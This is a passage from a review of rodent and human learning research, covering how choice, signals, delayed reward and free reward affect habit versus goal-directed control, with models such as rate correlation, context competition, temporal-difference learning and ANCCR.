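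Kosaki and Dickinson's single-lever group is evidence against this, because those rats also ate two foods and still formed habits. The evidence isn't decisive, since one of their foods arrived whether or not they pressed the lever, and rats might pay less attention to the taste of food they haven't worked for.

### Levers presented in turn

If switching freely between levers protects against habits, taking the choice away should remove the protection. Hu and colleagues tested this in three experiments, each with 24 male rats that had two levers but never both at once. In the first experiment, each lever was available for five minutes at a time, three times per session, with a one-minute gap between turns. One lever earned pellets and the other vanilla-flavoured sugar solution.

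Half the rats worked on a rich schedule, with food available every 15 seconds on average. The other half moved within a few days to a lean one that averaged 90 seconds. After 15 sessions, only the rats on the lean schedule pressed less on the lever whose food now disgusted them.

The result for the lean rats shows that a free choice isn't necessary. The evidence that the rich group formed habits is weaker. The test of whether devaluation affected the two groups differently did not reach significance (p = 0.09), although the rich rats pressed more than the lean rats for the devalued food, relative to their rates in training (p = 0.02).

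If those habits are real, they are a problem for the correlation theory. Suppose a rat presses steadily throughout a five-minute turn. At the end, its 400-second memory holds 15 samples with presses on that lever and five with neither presses nor food from it. If food arrives at random, the correlation is about 0.5 on the rich schedule and 0.2 on the lean one, so the rats on the rich schedule should have been more goal-directed. Garr's proposal, that goal-directed control grows with every pairing of action and outcome, has the same problem, because the rats on the rich schedule had about 1,400 rewards and those on the lean one about 470.

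That difference in rewards could have produced the habits, so the second experiment reversed it. Hu and colleagues ended each turn after a set number of rewards, which shortened the rich rats' turns to about one minute and lengthened the lean rats' turns to about 24 minutes. Now the rich rats earned about 470 rewards and the lean rats about 1,400. Devaluation reduced pressing (p = 0.004), with no detectable difference between the groups.

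So a rich schedule did not produce habits with few rewards, and many rewards did not produce them on a lean schedule. The lean rats had earned about 700 rewards on each lever, more than the 500 that had been enough for habits in Adams's rats with a single lever. This is hard to square with the view that habits simply build up with the number of rewarded presses. (The design changed more than that number, though: the lean rats spent well over two hours a session with the levers, and the rich rats about six minutes.)

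The lean rats pose a different problem for the correlation theory. A memory of under seven minutes usually falls within a single 24-minute turn, so the rat would seldom compare the two levers. The problem is worse for Colwill and Rescorla's rats, because they practised their two actions in separate sessions. The theory would have to rely on the few minutes around each change of lever or, as Hu and colleagues suggest, on a memory that joins separate episodes in the same chamber. A longer memory would make the rich rats' habits in the first experiment even harder to explain, because it would contain more of the contrast that is supposed to prevent habits.

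In the third experiment, rats earned the same type of pellet on both levers, but one lever was on the rich schedule and the other on the lean one. Each rat earned about 235 pellets on the rich lever and 700 on the lean lever. Half of the rats then became ill after eating pellets, and the other half became ill at other times.

The rats with an aversion pressed less on both levers, although by the correlation theory the lean lever should have been under little or no goal-directed control. Pellets came about six times as fast on the other lever, and about twice as fast while the lean lever was away, even counting the gaps, so pressing the lean lever went with getting fewer pellets. Rats that earned food during every tone formed habits despite the breaks between tones, which is evidence against a possible defence of the theory, that the rat compares each lever mainly with the empty gap next to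 it. If it did, a single lever with regular breaks should stay goal-directed too.

The result also conflicts with Holland's. Hu and colleagues point out that Holland used identical schedules for his two responses, whereas they used different ones, which may have helped the rats tell the levers apart. This explanation is plausible, but it implies that telling the actions apart is what matters, and that using different foods is only one way to help rats do so.

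Devaluation had a larger effect on the rich lever than on the lean lever (p = 0.001), but rats with the aversion also kept up more of their earlier pressing on the rich lever (p = 0.02). Both results are possible because the rats that still liked the pellets pressed the rich lever so much more in the test. Hu and colleagues conclude that goal-directed control and habit both grow faster when rewards come faster. This would also explain the first two experiments, if habit eventually dominates on a rich schedule. They call the idea speculative, and they developed it to fit these results.

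### When a signal makes the choice

In Turner and Balleine's experiments, both levers were always present, but a signal determined which one produced sugar pellets. During two minutes of noise with a steady light, presses on one lever produced pellets on an interval schedule. During two minutes of clicking with a flashing light, presses on the other lever produced the same pellets. Presses on the wrong lever, or between signals, produced nothing.

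After only six such sessions, ten rats acquired an aversion to the pellets and ten did not. In the unrewarded test, both groups pressed mainly the correct lever for each signal, and did so about equally often. The rats with the aversion pressed less once the lever gave pellets again, so a failure to acquire the aversion cannot explain why they pressed as often as the other rats in the unrewarded test.

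This is better evidence of habit than insensitivity to devaluation alone, because a rat that was confused about the pellets might also fail to adjust, but it wouldn't keep matching each lever to its signal. Turner and Balleine describe the result as the first demonstration of habits in a task with two concurrently trained responses.

Since both levers earned the same food, the habits could have come from the shared food or from the signals. A second experiment with 23 rats helps separate these explanations. For the last three sessions, one signal led to food on only half of its presentations, while the other remained reliable. The rats with an aversion now pressed less on the correct lever during the unreliable signal (p = 0.01), but showed no detectable reduction during the reliable one. Both levers still earned the same pellets, so a shared food is not enough to produce a habit.

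The attention account predicts this result and the correlation theory predicts the opposite, just as they did for the tones that only sometimes brought food. Turner and Balleine suggest that the unrewarded presentations might draw the rat's attention back to what its presses produce.

Signals don't always lead to habits. Colwill and Rescorla trained rats to make two responses for two foods, and which response earned which food depended on which of two signals was present. The rats used the signals to get the food they still wanted, which they could not have done by habit.

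Choices between different rewards can become habitual too. In *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting*, Vandaele, Guillem and Ahmed (2020) gave rats repeated, separate opportunities to choose between cocaine and the sweetener saccharin, and the rats came to prefer saccharin. According to *A Review of Behavioral Economic Manipulations Affecting Drug versus Nondrug Choice*, this preference did not change when the rats could drink their fill of saccharin or when it was paired with illness. In an earlier experiment, thirsty rats that had preferred water to cocaine kept choosing water even when they could drink freely before and during the session, though they often left it undrunk.

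These rats formed habits even though they could choose freely between two very different rewards. The separate trials may explain this, as in the lever-insertion experiment by Vandaele and colleagues. A different explanation comes from the model in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, in which an animal works out the consequences of its actions only when this is worth the time. Doing so remains worthwhile when two rewards are about equally good, but when one is clearly better, the animal can choose by habit. Kosaki and Dickinson's grain and sugar would be close in value, whereas saccharin and cocaine would not.

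Another possibility is that the rats didn't want the cocaine. In that case, even a goal-directed rat might have had no reason to switch to it once it no longer wanted saccharin.

### Free choice, different rewards and signals

Free choice seems to be the least important of the three factors. Colwill and Rescorla's rats and Hu's lean rats stayed goal-directed without it, and rats that could choose between saccharin and cocaine apparently still formed habits.

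Different rewards have better support, because in Holland's experiment they alone determined whether the protection appeared. They can't be strictly necessary, given Hu's third experiment and Turner and Balleine's second, and the habitual preference for saccharin over cocaine suggests that they aren't always sufficient. Reliable signals seem able to remove the protection, most easily when both actions earn the same reward. But rats can form habits without an explicit signal, as Kosaki and Dickinson's single-lever group did.

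The most dependable protection against habits is therefore two actions that each earn a different reward, with no signal showing which one will be rewarded. The rat then can't choose an action from the chamber alone, so remembering what each action produces has some use. The correlation theory is right that different rewards matter, but its explanation is probably wrong, since rats can stay goal-directed even when their two actions are too far apart in time to be compared within the memory the theory assumes.

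## Delayed reward and habit formation

A reward can depend completely on an action even when it is delayed. Suppose every lever press produces a pellet 20 seconds later, and pellets never come otherwise. A rat that presses twice as often still gets twice as much food. The delay changes the contiguity between press and pellet but not the feedback function. Adding a delay to a ratio schedule therefore tests the effect of contiguity more cleanly than switching to an interval schedule.

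A rat may find it hard to tell a delayed reward from one that doesn't depend on pressing. Psychologists often measure contingency as ΔP, the chance of the outcome when the animal acts minus its chance when the animal doesn't. Suppose a rat presses once every 30 seconds and its session is divided into ten-second periods. If food comes immediately, every period with a press contains a pellet and no other period does, so ΔP is 1. If food comes 20 seconds later, each pellet arrives two periods after its press, so periods with a press never contain a pellet but half of the others do, and ΔP is −0.5. A rat that kept count over ten-second periods would conclude that pressing prevents food, but over periods of several minutes it would find that more presses bring more pellets.

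### Learning to press for late food

Dickinson, Watt and Griffiths (1992), in *Free-operant Acquisition with Delayed Reinforcement*, trained hungry rats with delays of up to 64 seconds. The first press in each second scheduled food to arrive after a fixed delay. Rats learned to press with delays of up to 32 seconds, but longer delays slowed learning and reduced how much they eventually pressed. With a 64-second delay, they pressed no more than yoked control rats whose food did not depend on their own pressing.

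In a final experiment, some rats trained with the 64-second delay spent time in the chamber before each session, with the lever removed. These rats learned to press more than their controls, while rats without this exposure again did not. The exposure can't have taught them anything about the lever, and the delay was unchanged.

The likely explanation is that the chamber competes with the press as a predictor of food. When the pellet arrives, a minute has passed since the press, but the rat is still in the chamber. Cheung and Cardinal (2005), in *Hippocampal lesions facilitate instrumental learning with delayed reinforcement but induce impulsive choice*, describe the rat's task as distinguishing the chance of food after pressing in the chamber from the chance of food in the chamber alone. Time in the chamber without food lowers the latter, which makes it easier to notice how much pressing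 raises the chance of food.

Dickinson, Watt and Varga (1996), in *Context Conditioning and Free-operant Acquisition under Delayed Reinforcement*, tested this explanation with a 32-second delay. Exposure to the chamber again helped rats learn, but less so if free food arrived during the exposure. The free food could have made the rats less hungry or taught them that food comes without pressing. However, rats learned better when a brief sound signalled each free delivery. The sound predicted the free food better than the chamber did, but didn't make it any less filling.

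Cheung and Cardinal tested the same idea by damaging the hippocampus, which helps animals learn about their surroundings, in 27 rats and comparing them with 16 controls. Without a delay, the damaged rats pressed less than the controls. With a 10-second delay the groups pressed about equally, and with a 20-second delay the damaged rats pressed somewhat more, though the difference over the whole of training was not significant (p = 0.14). Delay therefore impaired the damaged rats less than it impaired the controls (p = 0.02), as expected if they were worse at associating the chamber with food. Part of this interaction comes from how little the damaged rats pressed without a delay, so it is only moderate support for the idea.

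### Devaluation after a 20-second delay

These experiments measured only how much rats pressed. Urcelay and Jonkman (2019), in *Delayed rewards facilitate habit formation*, used devaluation to test whether a delay also weakens goal-directed control. According to Perez and Urcelay (2025), in *Delayed rewards weaken human goal directed actions*, each rat in the first experiment learned to press two levers in two different settings. In one setting, every press produced a pellet immediately, and in the other, every press produced a different kind of pellet 20 seconds later. The foods were sucrose and chocolate-flavoured pellets, and the experimenters varied which came late.

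After six days of training, the rats ate one of the foods until they were full and then had an unrewarded test. This devaluation reduced pressing for the food that had come immediately, but not for the food that had come after a delay.

In the second experiment, the experimenters put rats in the experimental setting without the lever or any food immediately before each session with the 20-second delay. This exposure kept the rats sensitive to devaluation, so a 20-second delay does not always produce insensitivity.

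Rewarding every press for six days should strongly favour goal-directed control, because it combines short training with a steep feedback function. The first experiment shows that a delay can still remove sensitivity to devaluation under these conditions. This makes it more plausible that interval schedules produce habits through longer gaps between presses and rewards, which Jones and colleagues had listed as a possibility. But on an ordinary interval schedule, the pellet still arrives immediately after the press that earns it, so a delay of 20 seconds after every press is a much more drastic change.

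### How a delay could weaken goal-directed control

Baum pointed out in 1973 that his correlational law predicted that delays would impair learning. In Perez and Dickinson's model, the rat counts presses and pellets in samples of 20 seconds. With a 16-second delay, a pellet falls into the same sample as its press only if the press came in the first four seconds. With delays of 32 or 64 seconds, it never does. For a rat that presses at random and earns a pellet with every press, the correlation works out as

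ρ = 1 − d/L

where d is the delay and L is the length of a sample. Once the delay is as long as the sample, the correlation is zero. A five-second delay therefore lowers it from 1 to 0.75, a 16-second delay to 0.2 and a 20-second delay to 0, which fits the rats' insensitivity to devaluation.

This prediction depends heavily on the length of the samples. With 120-second samples, the correlation at a 20-second delay would still be 0.83. Perez and Dickinson found that sample length made little difference in schedules that delivered food without a delay. When food is delayed, their choice of 20-second samples determines whether the theory predicts the result correctly.

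The formula also gives a correlation of zero for delays of both 32 and 64 seconds, but rats learned with the 32-second delay and not with the 64-second one. The theory could account for this if rats press in bouts that last longer than a sample, because delayed pellets would then often arrive while the rat was still pressing frequently.

Perez and Urcelay argue that the theory also explains why exposure to the empty setting helps. A rat that has just been there starts the session with a memory full of samples that contain neither presses nor pellets. When it begins to press, the new samples contain both. Suppose half of the samples in memory are still empty, and the rat averages two presses per sample in the other half. The correlation between presses and pellets is then about 0.5, even if the delay has removed any correlation within the session.

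But the empty samples drop out of the memory after about seven minutes. The rats without exposure had presumably just come from their home cages, which also had no lever, so the theory works only if time outside the experimental setting doesn't count. The effect of the sound in the 1996 experiment is harder to explain with this theory. The free food enters the memory whether or not a sound signals it, so the sound should not have affected the correlation.

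A simpler explanation is that the rat learns less from each pairing of a press and a pellet when the pellet comes late. This follows from Garr and colleagues' proposal about contiguity, and it fits Urcelay and Jonkman's first experiment. By itself, it doesn't explain the second, because time in an empty chamber doesn't shorten the delay between press and pellet.

Competition between the lever press and the chamber for association with food explains both experiments. When food is delayed, the rat associates it with the chamber and learns little about what the lever does. Exposure to the chamber without food weakens that association, so the rat learns more about the lever. This is the best of the three explanations on current evidence, although the experiment with the sound measured only how well rats learned to press, not whether their pressing was goal-directed.

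Repeating that experiment with a devaluation test would help separate the explanations. All the rats would press a lever for food that came 20 seconds later. Before each session, they would receive free pellets of the same kind in the chamber with the lever removed, and for half of the rats a sound would signal each pellet. If rats credit the delayed food to the chamber instead of to their pressing, those that hear the sound should be more sensitive to devaluation. The correlation theory predicts no difference between the groups, and so does the idea that rats learn less from delayed pellets.

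Longer training would distinguish between the last two explanations. According to Hu and colleagues, slow learning about the outcome could make pressing look habitual at first and goal-directed later. If delayed food has its effect by slowing this learning, rats given many more sessions should become sensitive to devaluation. Under the correlation theory, extra training should not make them sensitive, because it tends to make pressing steadier and the correlation lower.

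### Late food may also be worth less

Delay could affect the value of the food rather than what the rat knows about the lever. If a rat cares little about a pellet that is 20 seconds away, making that pellet unattractive removes little of its reason to press. Rats do discount delayed food, as another experiment by Cheung and Cardinal showed. Rats chose between one pellet immediately and four pellets later, and chose the four less often as the delay grew.

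It is hard to see, though, why sitting in an empty chamber would make delayed food more valuable. Results from rats with hippocampal damage also suggest that learning about delayed food and valuing it are separate. Delay impaired learning less in these rats than in the controls, yet the damaged rats were less willing to wait for the four pellets.

A signal during the delay could also affect learning and value. Behaviorist Book Club, a website that summarises research for practitioners, describes a 1993 experiment in which rats could learn with delayed food without a signal, but a signal helped. Cheung and Cardinal note that a stimulus filling the gap also improves Pavlovian learning, either because it reduces competition from the surroundings or because the stimulus itself becomes rewarding. A rat might therefore press more when a tone follows each press because it likes the tone, without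 knowing any better which food comes next. Only a devaluation test could show whether signalling the delay keeps the rat's pressing goal-directed.

### Weak learning or a strong habit

Because delay slows learning, Urcelay and Jonkman's rats might have learned less about the delayed lever in six days. A rat that presses rarely also has less room to reduce its pressing when the food loses its value.

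Rats can learn something across a 20-second delay. Cardinal and Cheung (2005), in *Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement*, gave rats one lever that produced a pellet for every press and another that did nothing. Delays of 10 and 20 seconds slowed learning and lowered the final rate of pressing, but every group came to press the working lever more than the other. However, a rat could favour the working lever either because it expected food or because it had formed a stimulus-response link.

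The exposure experiment doesn't rule out a general lack of learning either. Exposure helped rats learn to press in the 1992 study, so the exposed rats in the 2019 study may have stayed goal-directed because they had learned more overall. A better test would give rats with immediate food less training, so that they pressed no more than the rats with delayed food. If devaluation still affected only the rats with immediate food, a general lack of learning would be a much less likely explanation.

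The objection is also a reason to doubt that the result is habit formation. Urcelay and Jonkman found that delay weakened goal-directed control, but this doesn't show that it strengthened habits. A delay should also weaken a stimulus-response link, because food no longer promptly follows the press that earned it.

When a reward is delayed, presses made during the wait could sustain a habit. If a rat presses at random moments, 12 times a minute on average, and each pellet arrives 20 seconds after the press that earned it, the pellet comes on average about five seconds after the latest press. That press usually didn't earn the pellet, but on Thorndike's view the pellet would still strengthen the link between the situation and pressing. A delay could therefore leave the rat with a modest habit and very little knowledge of what the lever does.

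### A five-second delay in people

Perez and Urcelay describe the 2019 study as the only evidence from rodents on how delay affects sensitivity to devaluation. Their own three experiments tested 290 people, who played stockbrokers trading in two cities. In each city, participants pressed one key to buy shares in one fictitious company and another key to buy shares in a second. A message named the company immediately after each purchase in one city and five seconds after it in the other. After two blocks of two minutes in each city, participants learned that one company had crashed and the other was doing better. They then kept trading without the messages.

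People pressed less in the city with the delay in all three experiments. The evidence that delay made them less sensitive to the news about the companies is much weaker. Perez and Urcelay preregistered the third experiment and recruited 198 people to have a 90% chance of detecting the effect, but the planned analysis did not detect it (p = 0.10). When those participants' responses were averaged across the two cities, they didn't even clearly favour the company that was doing better (p = 0.72).

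The interaction between delay and value was significant only when Perez and Urcelay combined the data from all three experiments (p = 0.02). In the combined data, participants favoured the better company in the city with immediate messages but not in the other city. In an exploratory analysis that allowed for individual differences, the interaction appeared in two of the three experiments.

A small effect roughly fits the correlation theory, since a five-second delay would reduce the correlation only to 0.75. But participants could press both keys while waiting for a message and lose track of which key had bought which shares. Perez and Urcelay acknowledge this possibility and reply that the theory computes a separate correlation for each key. Their reply shows that the theory can also explain the result, but it doesn't rule out simple confusion. Giving people only one key in each city would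 largely avoid the problem.

In the second and third experiments, participants also reported which key went with which company. They scored an average of 1.24 out of 2 for the city with immediate messages and 0.96 for the city with delayed ones. The scores did not predict how much participants responded to the news, as they should have if delay weakens goal-directed control by weakening this knowledge. Perez and Urcelay conclude that a weaker correlation reduces both knowledge and goal-directed control. The measure may also be too crude to reveal a link. The scoring or reporting seems to contain an error, because the standard deviation given for both cities, 1.03, is larger than is possible for scores between 0 and 2.

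## Contingency degradation and its rival explanations

In contingency degradation, pellets still come right after the presses that earn them, but the experimenter adds free ones, so the rat gets food whether or not it presses. A goal-directed rat should then press less, because pressing no longer brings it anything extra. Researchers use contingency degradation as a second test of goal-directed control, alongside outcome devaluation. Delaying every pellet does roughly the opposite, since it keeps food dependent on pressing but separates the two in time.

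### Measuring contingency

The usual measure is again ΔP. With O for the outcome and A for the action, it is:

ΔP = P(O|A) − P(O|no A)

A rat that can press at any time has no separate trials on which it acts or fails to act. The psychologist L. J. Hammond solved this problem by dividing the session into one-second periods and setting one chance of reward for seconds with a press and another for seconds without. Suppose pressing earns pellets with a chance of 0.05 per second:

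| Free reward | Chance with a press | Chance without a press | ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pellets 0.05 | Pellets 0 | 0.05 |
| Pellets | Pellets 0.05 | Pellets 0.05 | 0 |
| More pellets | Pellets 0.05 | Pellets 0.10 | −0.05 |
| Sugar solution | Pellets 0.05 | Pellets 0 | 0.05 for pellets |
| Sugar solution | Sugar 0 | Sugar 0.05 | −0.05 for sugar |

When ΔP is negative, pressing reduces the amount of food the rat gets, and Balleine expects responding to fall even faster. When the free reward is sugar, the rat has a 5% chance of a reward each second whether or not it presses. But the reward is a pellet if it presses and sugar if it doesn't, so a rat that wants both has a reason to keep pressing.

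### Free food takes time to eat

Hammond reported in 1980 that thirsty rats pressed much less for water once free water was just as likely in seconds without a press. A simple habit account doesn't predict this drop. If a rat presses in a random third of all seconds, more than half of the free rewards follow a press within two seconds. On Thorndike's view, those rewards should strengthen pressing even though pressing didn't produce them.

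Free rewards could also reduce pressing simply because a rat can't press while it is eating or drinking. Suppose a rat presses for 20 seconds of every minute and earns one pellet a minute, and the free schedule adds two more. If fetching and eating a pellet takes five seconds, the rat now spends 15 seconds a minute on food instead of five. Pressing would drop by nearly a fifth even if the rat had learned nothing from the free pellets.

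Free food could reduce responding by interrupting it. Balleine and Dickinson tested this explanation in 1998 by training rats to make two responses for two different foods and then giving one of the foods free. Free food interrupts both responses equally, but the rats cut back more on the response that earned the same food.

Jackson, Horst and colleagues (2016), in *Role of the Perigenual Anterior Cingulate and Orbitofrontal Cortex in Contingency Learning*, adapted the procedure for marmosets. The monkeys touched one side of a screen for blackcurrant juice and the other side for peach juice, in alternating sessions. In each second, a touch earned juice with a probability of 0.10. If the monkey didn't touch the screen, one of the juices came free with a probability of 0.05. ΔP was therefore 0.05 when the free juice matched the earned one and 0.10 when it didn't. Touching declined over the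 sessions in both conditions, perhaps partly because of the time spent drinking, but in the five monkeys without brain damage it declined faster when the juices matched.

An animal could also get tired of the food it receives free. Like a change in contingency, this would reduce the response that earns the same food more than other responses. But a temporary loss of appetite should build up during a session and be gone by the start of the next. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, checked for this in mice that licked a spout when an odour signalled water. In the sessions after the first one with free water, the mice licked less than controls even on the early trials, when they should still have been thirsty. This was a Pavlovian experiment, in which water came whether or not the mice licked, but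 the same check works for lever-pressing.

### How free food could reduce pressing

Comparing the same free food with a different one shows that the effect depends on which food the response earns. It doesn't show what the animal has learned. The causal-learning explanation, which Balleine favours, runs as follows:

1. The animal learns how often an outcome follows the action and how often it comes without the action.
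2. From the difference, it forms a belief about whether the action causes the outcome.
3. It performs the action only to the extent that it holds this belief and wants the outcome.

When free food brings ΔP to zero, the animal stops believing that pressing produces food, and any pressing that remains is habit. The rate-correlation theory is one version of this account, because free food removes the correlation between presses and pellets.

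Context competition, the explanation that best fitted the effects of delay, doesn't require the animal to compare acting with not acting. It applies to actions an idea that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner developed for Pavlovian signals. Perez and Dickinson credit Mackintosh and Dickinson with suggesting, in 1979, that errors of prediction drive both kinds of learning. The argument has four steps:

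1. The rat is in the chamber whenever food comes, so it can learn to expect food there.
2. Everything present when food comes contributes to a single prediction, and the rat learns only when that prediction is wrong.
3. Free food makes the chamber a good predictor of food.
4. The press then adds nothing to the prediction and loses its credit.

Before any free food, the chamber has a predictive strength of 0 and the press has a strength of 0.05. Once free pellets start, the chamber's strength rises towards 0.05. The combined prediction during a press can then reach 0.10, but a pellet still comes only 5% of the time, so the press loses strength. Learning settles when the chamber has a strength of 0.05 and the press has none. If the rat learns equally fast from food and from its absence, the strength of the press always ends up equal to ΔP, even though the rat never calculates ΔP.

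In another version of context competition, free food reduces pressing without weakening the rat's response-outcome association. The rat still knows that pressing leads to pellets, but it has little reason to press because it expects pellets anyway.

These explanations all predict less pressing. They differ in what should happen if the experimenter then devalues the food, or puts a signal before each free pellet:

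| Explanation | Does devaluation still reduce the response? | Does signalling the free food protect the response? |
|---|---|---|
| The rat learns that pressing makes no difference | No | Not if it goes by overall ΔP |
| The chamber takes credit from the press | No | Yes |
| The rat expects food anyway | Yes | Yes |

If free food has weakened the rat's knowledge of what the lever produces, devaluing that food should have little effect on how much the rat presses. If the rat keeps that knowledge, devaluation should still affect its behavior, at least when it can choose between levers. Suppose one lever earns pellets, which also come free, and another earns sugar. A rat that now finds pellets disgusting should prefer the sugar lever if it still knows which lever earns which food.

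A signal before each free delivery doesn't change overall ΔP, but it predicts the free food better than the chamber does. The chamber therefore gains less associative strength, and the rat doesn't expect food between signals. Dickinson, Watt and Varga had found something similar when the food for pressing was delayed. Rats learned to press more easily if a brief sound came before each free delivery.

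### What rats know after free food

Experimenters have tested this knowledge without devaluing any food. They taught rats that different signals predicted different foods. Such a signal makes a rat perform more of a response that has earned the same food, and the size of the increase indicates how strongly the rat links the response to that food. Each response first earned two foods. The experimenters then either gave one of those foods free as well, or stopped the response from earning it and gave it only free. After prolonged exposure to the free food, the signals for both foods still increased responding, and the increases did not detectably differ.

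In further experiments, rats earned one food by responding and received another food free. This time the signal for the earned food had the larger effect. Contingency therefore seems to matter while rats are learning what a response produces, but free food doesn't readily undo what they have learned.

This result supports the idea that rats press less because they expect food anyway. It counts against the causal learning account and the idea that the chamber competes with the press for association with food, because under both, the link between pressing and food should have weakened. But the signals may not have been a good test of that link. If thinking of a food prompts the response that used to go with it, a signal could increase responding even in a rat that no longer believes the response produces the food.

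Devaluation tests this belief more directly. *Response-independent outcome presentations weaken the instrumental response-outcome association* (Crimmins, Burton and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments that used it. In each one, free food reduced the response that earned that food but not the other response. In the first two, rats had two levers that earned different foods, and the reduced response was still sensitive to devaluation. Taken at face value, this result means that the rats pressed less without losing knowledge of what the lever earned.

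However, a rat can see and approach a lever as well as press it. If pellets always come when the rat is at the left lever, that lever could become a Pavlovian signal for pellets. A rat that no longer wants pellets might then avoid the left lever without knowing what pressing it does.

The third experiment therefore used a single upright lever that the rats could push left for one food or right for the other. Because both responses used the same lever in the same place, the rats couldn't predict the food from the lever's appearance. Giving one food for free again reduced the response that earned it, but this response was now insensitive to devaluation, while the other remained sensitive. Crimmins and colleagues conclude that free food can weaken one response-outcome association and leave another intact.

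This is the best evidence that degradation changes what a rat knows. It is also the kind of test that Perez and Dickinson said was missing when they predicted that free food would lower goal-directed strength. But free food had already reduced the response, which left less room for devaluation to reduce it further. It is also unclear why free pellets in the first two experiments would have weakened the link between pressing and pellets but not the one between the lever and pellets, since they should have made the lever a less specific signal too.

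Even so, the third experiment suggests that any experiment with separate levers or chains for different foods may overestimate how much rats know about their actions. This includes many of the studies in which a choice between two responses appeared to keep rats from forming habits.

Burton, Kumar and colleagues (2024) report in *Response-independent outcome presentations dissociate stimulus and value based choice* that free outcomes affect choices guided by signals differently from choices guided by an outcome's value. If so, the signal experiments can't establish what a devaluation test would have shown, and their conflict with the single-lever result is less puzzling.

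None of these devaluation results shows whether the animals learn that their action has less causal effect on the food, or whether the chamber becomes associated with the food and weakens the action's association with it. Putting a signal before the free food would help distinguish these explanations. Qian and colleagues used such a signal, but they studied associations between odours and rewards rather than between actions and rewards.

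### Signalled and unsignalled water

The mice learned that odour A led to water 75% of the time and odour B never did. Odour A came on 40% of trials, odour B on 20%, and the remaining 40% were blank. Water never came without odour A, so ΔP for odour A was 0.75. One group then received water on 75% of the blank trials. Half of all trials without odour A now brought water, which lowered ΔP to 0.25. Another group received the same extra water, but a new odour, C, came before it, and ΔP was again 0.25.

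The mice that got unsignalled water licked less to odour A, but those that got signalled water did not, so overall ΔP can't have determined their licking.

A causal learner that took odour C into account could still behave this way. On trials without odour C, water came only after odour A, so ΔP on those trials was still 0.75. The experiment counts against the idea that animals compare all trials with the cue to all trials without it, but not against causal learning in general.

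Qian and colleagues explain the result with temporal-difference learning, a method from machine learning in which the learner continually updates its estimate of future reward. At each moment the prediction error is

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is any reward received, V is the value of a situation, and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. No water arrives with odour A, so the error when the mouse smells it is the discounted value of the odour minus the value of waiting just before it. If these values are 0.6 and 0.1, the error is 0.5. If free water can arrive at any time, the value of waiting rises, say to 0.3, and the error shrinks to 0.3. Signalled water adds less to the value of waiting, because the mouse has to smell odour C first and then wait for the water.

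Dopamine, a chemical messenger widely thought to carry such prediction errors, followed this pattern. Dopamine neurons' response to odour A fell considerably with unsignalled water and fell less with signalled water.

In this model, odour A keeps the same value because it still leads to water 75% of the time, but its advantage over waiting shrinks. This is close to the idea that an animal expects food anyway, and it fits Qian and colleagues' finding that mice returned to their earlier level of licking as soon as the free water stopped. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, which models an experiment of the same design, proposes a related explanation, that short bursts of dopamine directly drive responding. If so, free water can reduce licking by shrinking the burst, even if the mouse's prediction is unchanged.

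### Learning backwards from rewards

A rival theory has the animal start from the reward and look back. In a model called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), the animal stores how often a reward has had a given cue before it. It then works out how likely the cue is to lead to reward:

P(reward|cue) = P(cue|reward) × P(reward)/P(cue)

In Qian and colleagues' experiment, odour A occurred on 40% of trials. At first, 30% of trials brought water, and the odour came before every reward, so the formula gives 1 × 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. With free water, 60% of trials brought water and odour A came before only half of the rewards, so the formula gives 0.5 × 0.60/0.40, which is still 0.75. The stored memory has halved, although the odour predicts water as well as before. In the model, free rewards reduce responding because the model also compares this with what would happen by chance.

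Garr, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies*, tested rats with two cues, each for a different food. When one food also came without a cue, the rats approached less in response to the cue for that food. Proponents of ANCCR have argued that it explains dopamine in such experiments better than temporal-difference learning. The signalled water is a problem for this argument because it reduces the share of rewards that follow odour A just as much as unsignalled water does. Qian and colleagues also argue that the earlier failures of temporal-difference learning came from assuming that animals predict nothing between trials.

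ANCCR did better in a different test. It predicts that the memory linking a cue to reward survives extinction, because the animal gets no rewards from which to look back, and that rewards without the cue erase it. Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, taught mice that two tones each led to sugar solution half the time. They then stopped rewarding tone A. Some mice now heard only tone A, while others also heard tone B, which still led to sugar. Later, neither tone led to sugar for a phase, and then both did again.

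The mice that had heard only tone A resumed licking to it within a few trials. Of the mice that had received sugar after tone B, 40% never relearned tone A, and the rest relearned it about as slowly as they had first learned it. When Jeong and colleagues suppressed dopamine neurons as the sugar arrived after tone B, the mice relearned tone A quickly, so the rewards seem to erase the memory through dopamine.

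One prediction-error model can explain the difference between the first two groups. In this model, animals treat extinction as a new situation, and so keep their old memories, unless continuing rewards make it resemble the old one. The model did not reproduce the effect of suppressing dopamine, though Jeong and colleagues allow that the fault may lie in its details rather than its basic idea. Results from another group of mice are better evidence against the idea itself. These mice first had five sessions of tone A without sugar, like the mice that kept the memory, and then had separate sessions in which tone B was followed by sugar. They also relearned tone A slowly. The later rewards, rather than how the mice had interpreted the extinction sessions, seem to have caused the slow relearning.

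Qian and colleagues' mice recovered at once, but the two findings are compatible. Odour A still led to water while free water was available, so half of all rewards followed it. In Jeong and colleagues' experiment, no reward followed tone A during the phase that erased the memory. Prediction error explains why signalling the extra water protected odour A, but ANCCR doesn't, and that question remains unresolved.

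Free rewards also shorten the time between rewards, which may itself reduce learning. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) reports that mice learn more from each pairing of cue and reward in proportion to the time between rewards. If this applies to actions, the rat that earns one pellet a minute and gets two more free would learn only a third as much from each earned pellet as it would without the free ones. But the time between rewards can't explain the effect of odour C, because the mice got rewards equally often whether the water was signalled or unsignalled.

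### Looking for action-outcome contingency in the brain

Odours and tones occur regardless of what the animal does, so these experiments don't show how it learns about its own actions. Balleine reports that rodents with damage to the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the brain, or to the posterior dorsomedial striatum kept responding as if neither contingency nor value had changed. In the marmosets, damage to either of two frontal areas removed the difference between the effects of free juice that matched the earned juice and free juice that didn't, though each group had only four or five animals. The two tests of goal-directed control therefore depend on some of the same circuits, but the damage doesn't show what those circuits compute.

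The review *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* reports that activity in the human medial prefrontal cortex has tracked the recent correlation between responding and reward. Dickinson's theory requires a signal like this. But the same activity could come from a prediction-error learning process whose predictions happen to rise and fall with the correlation.

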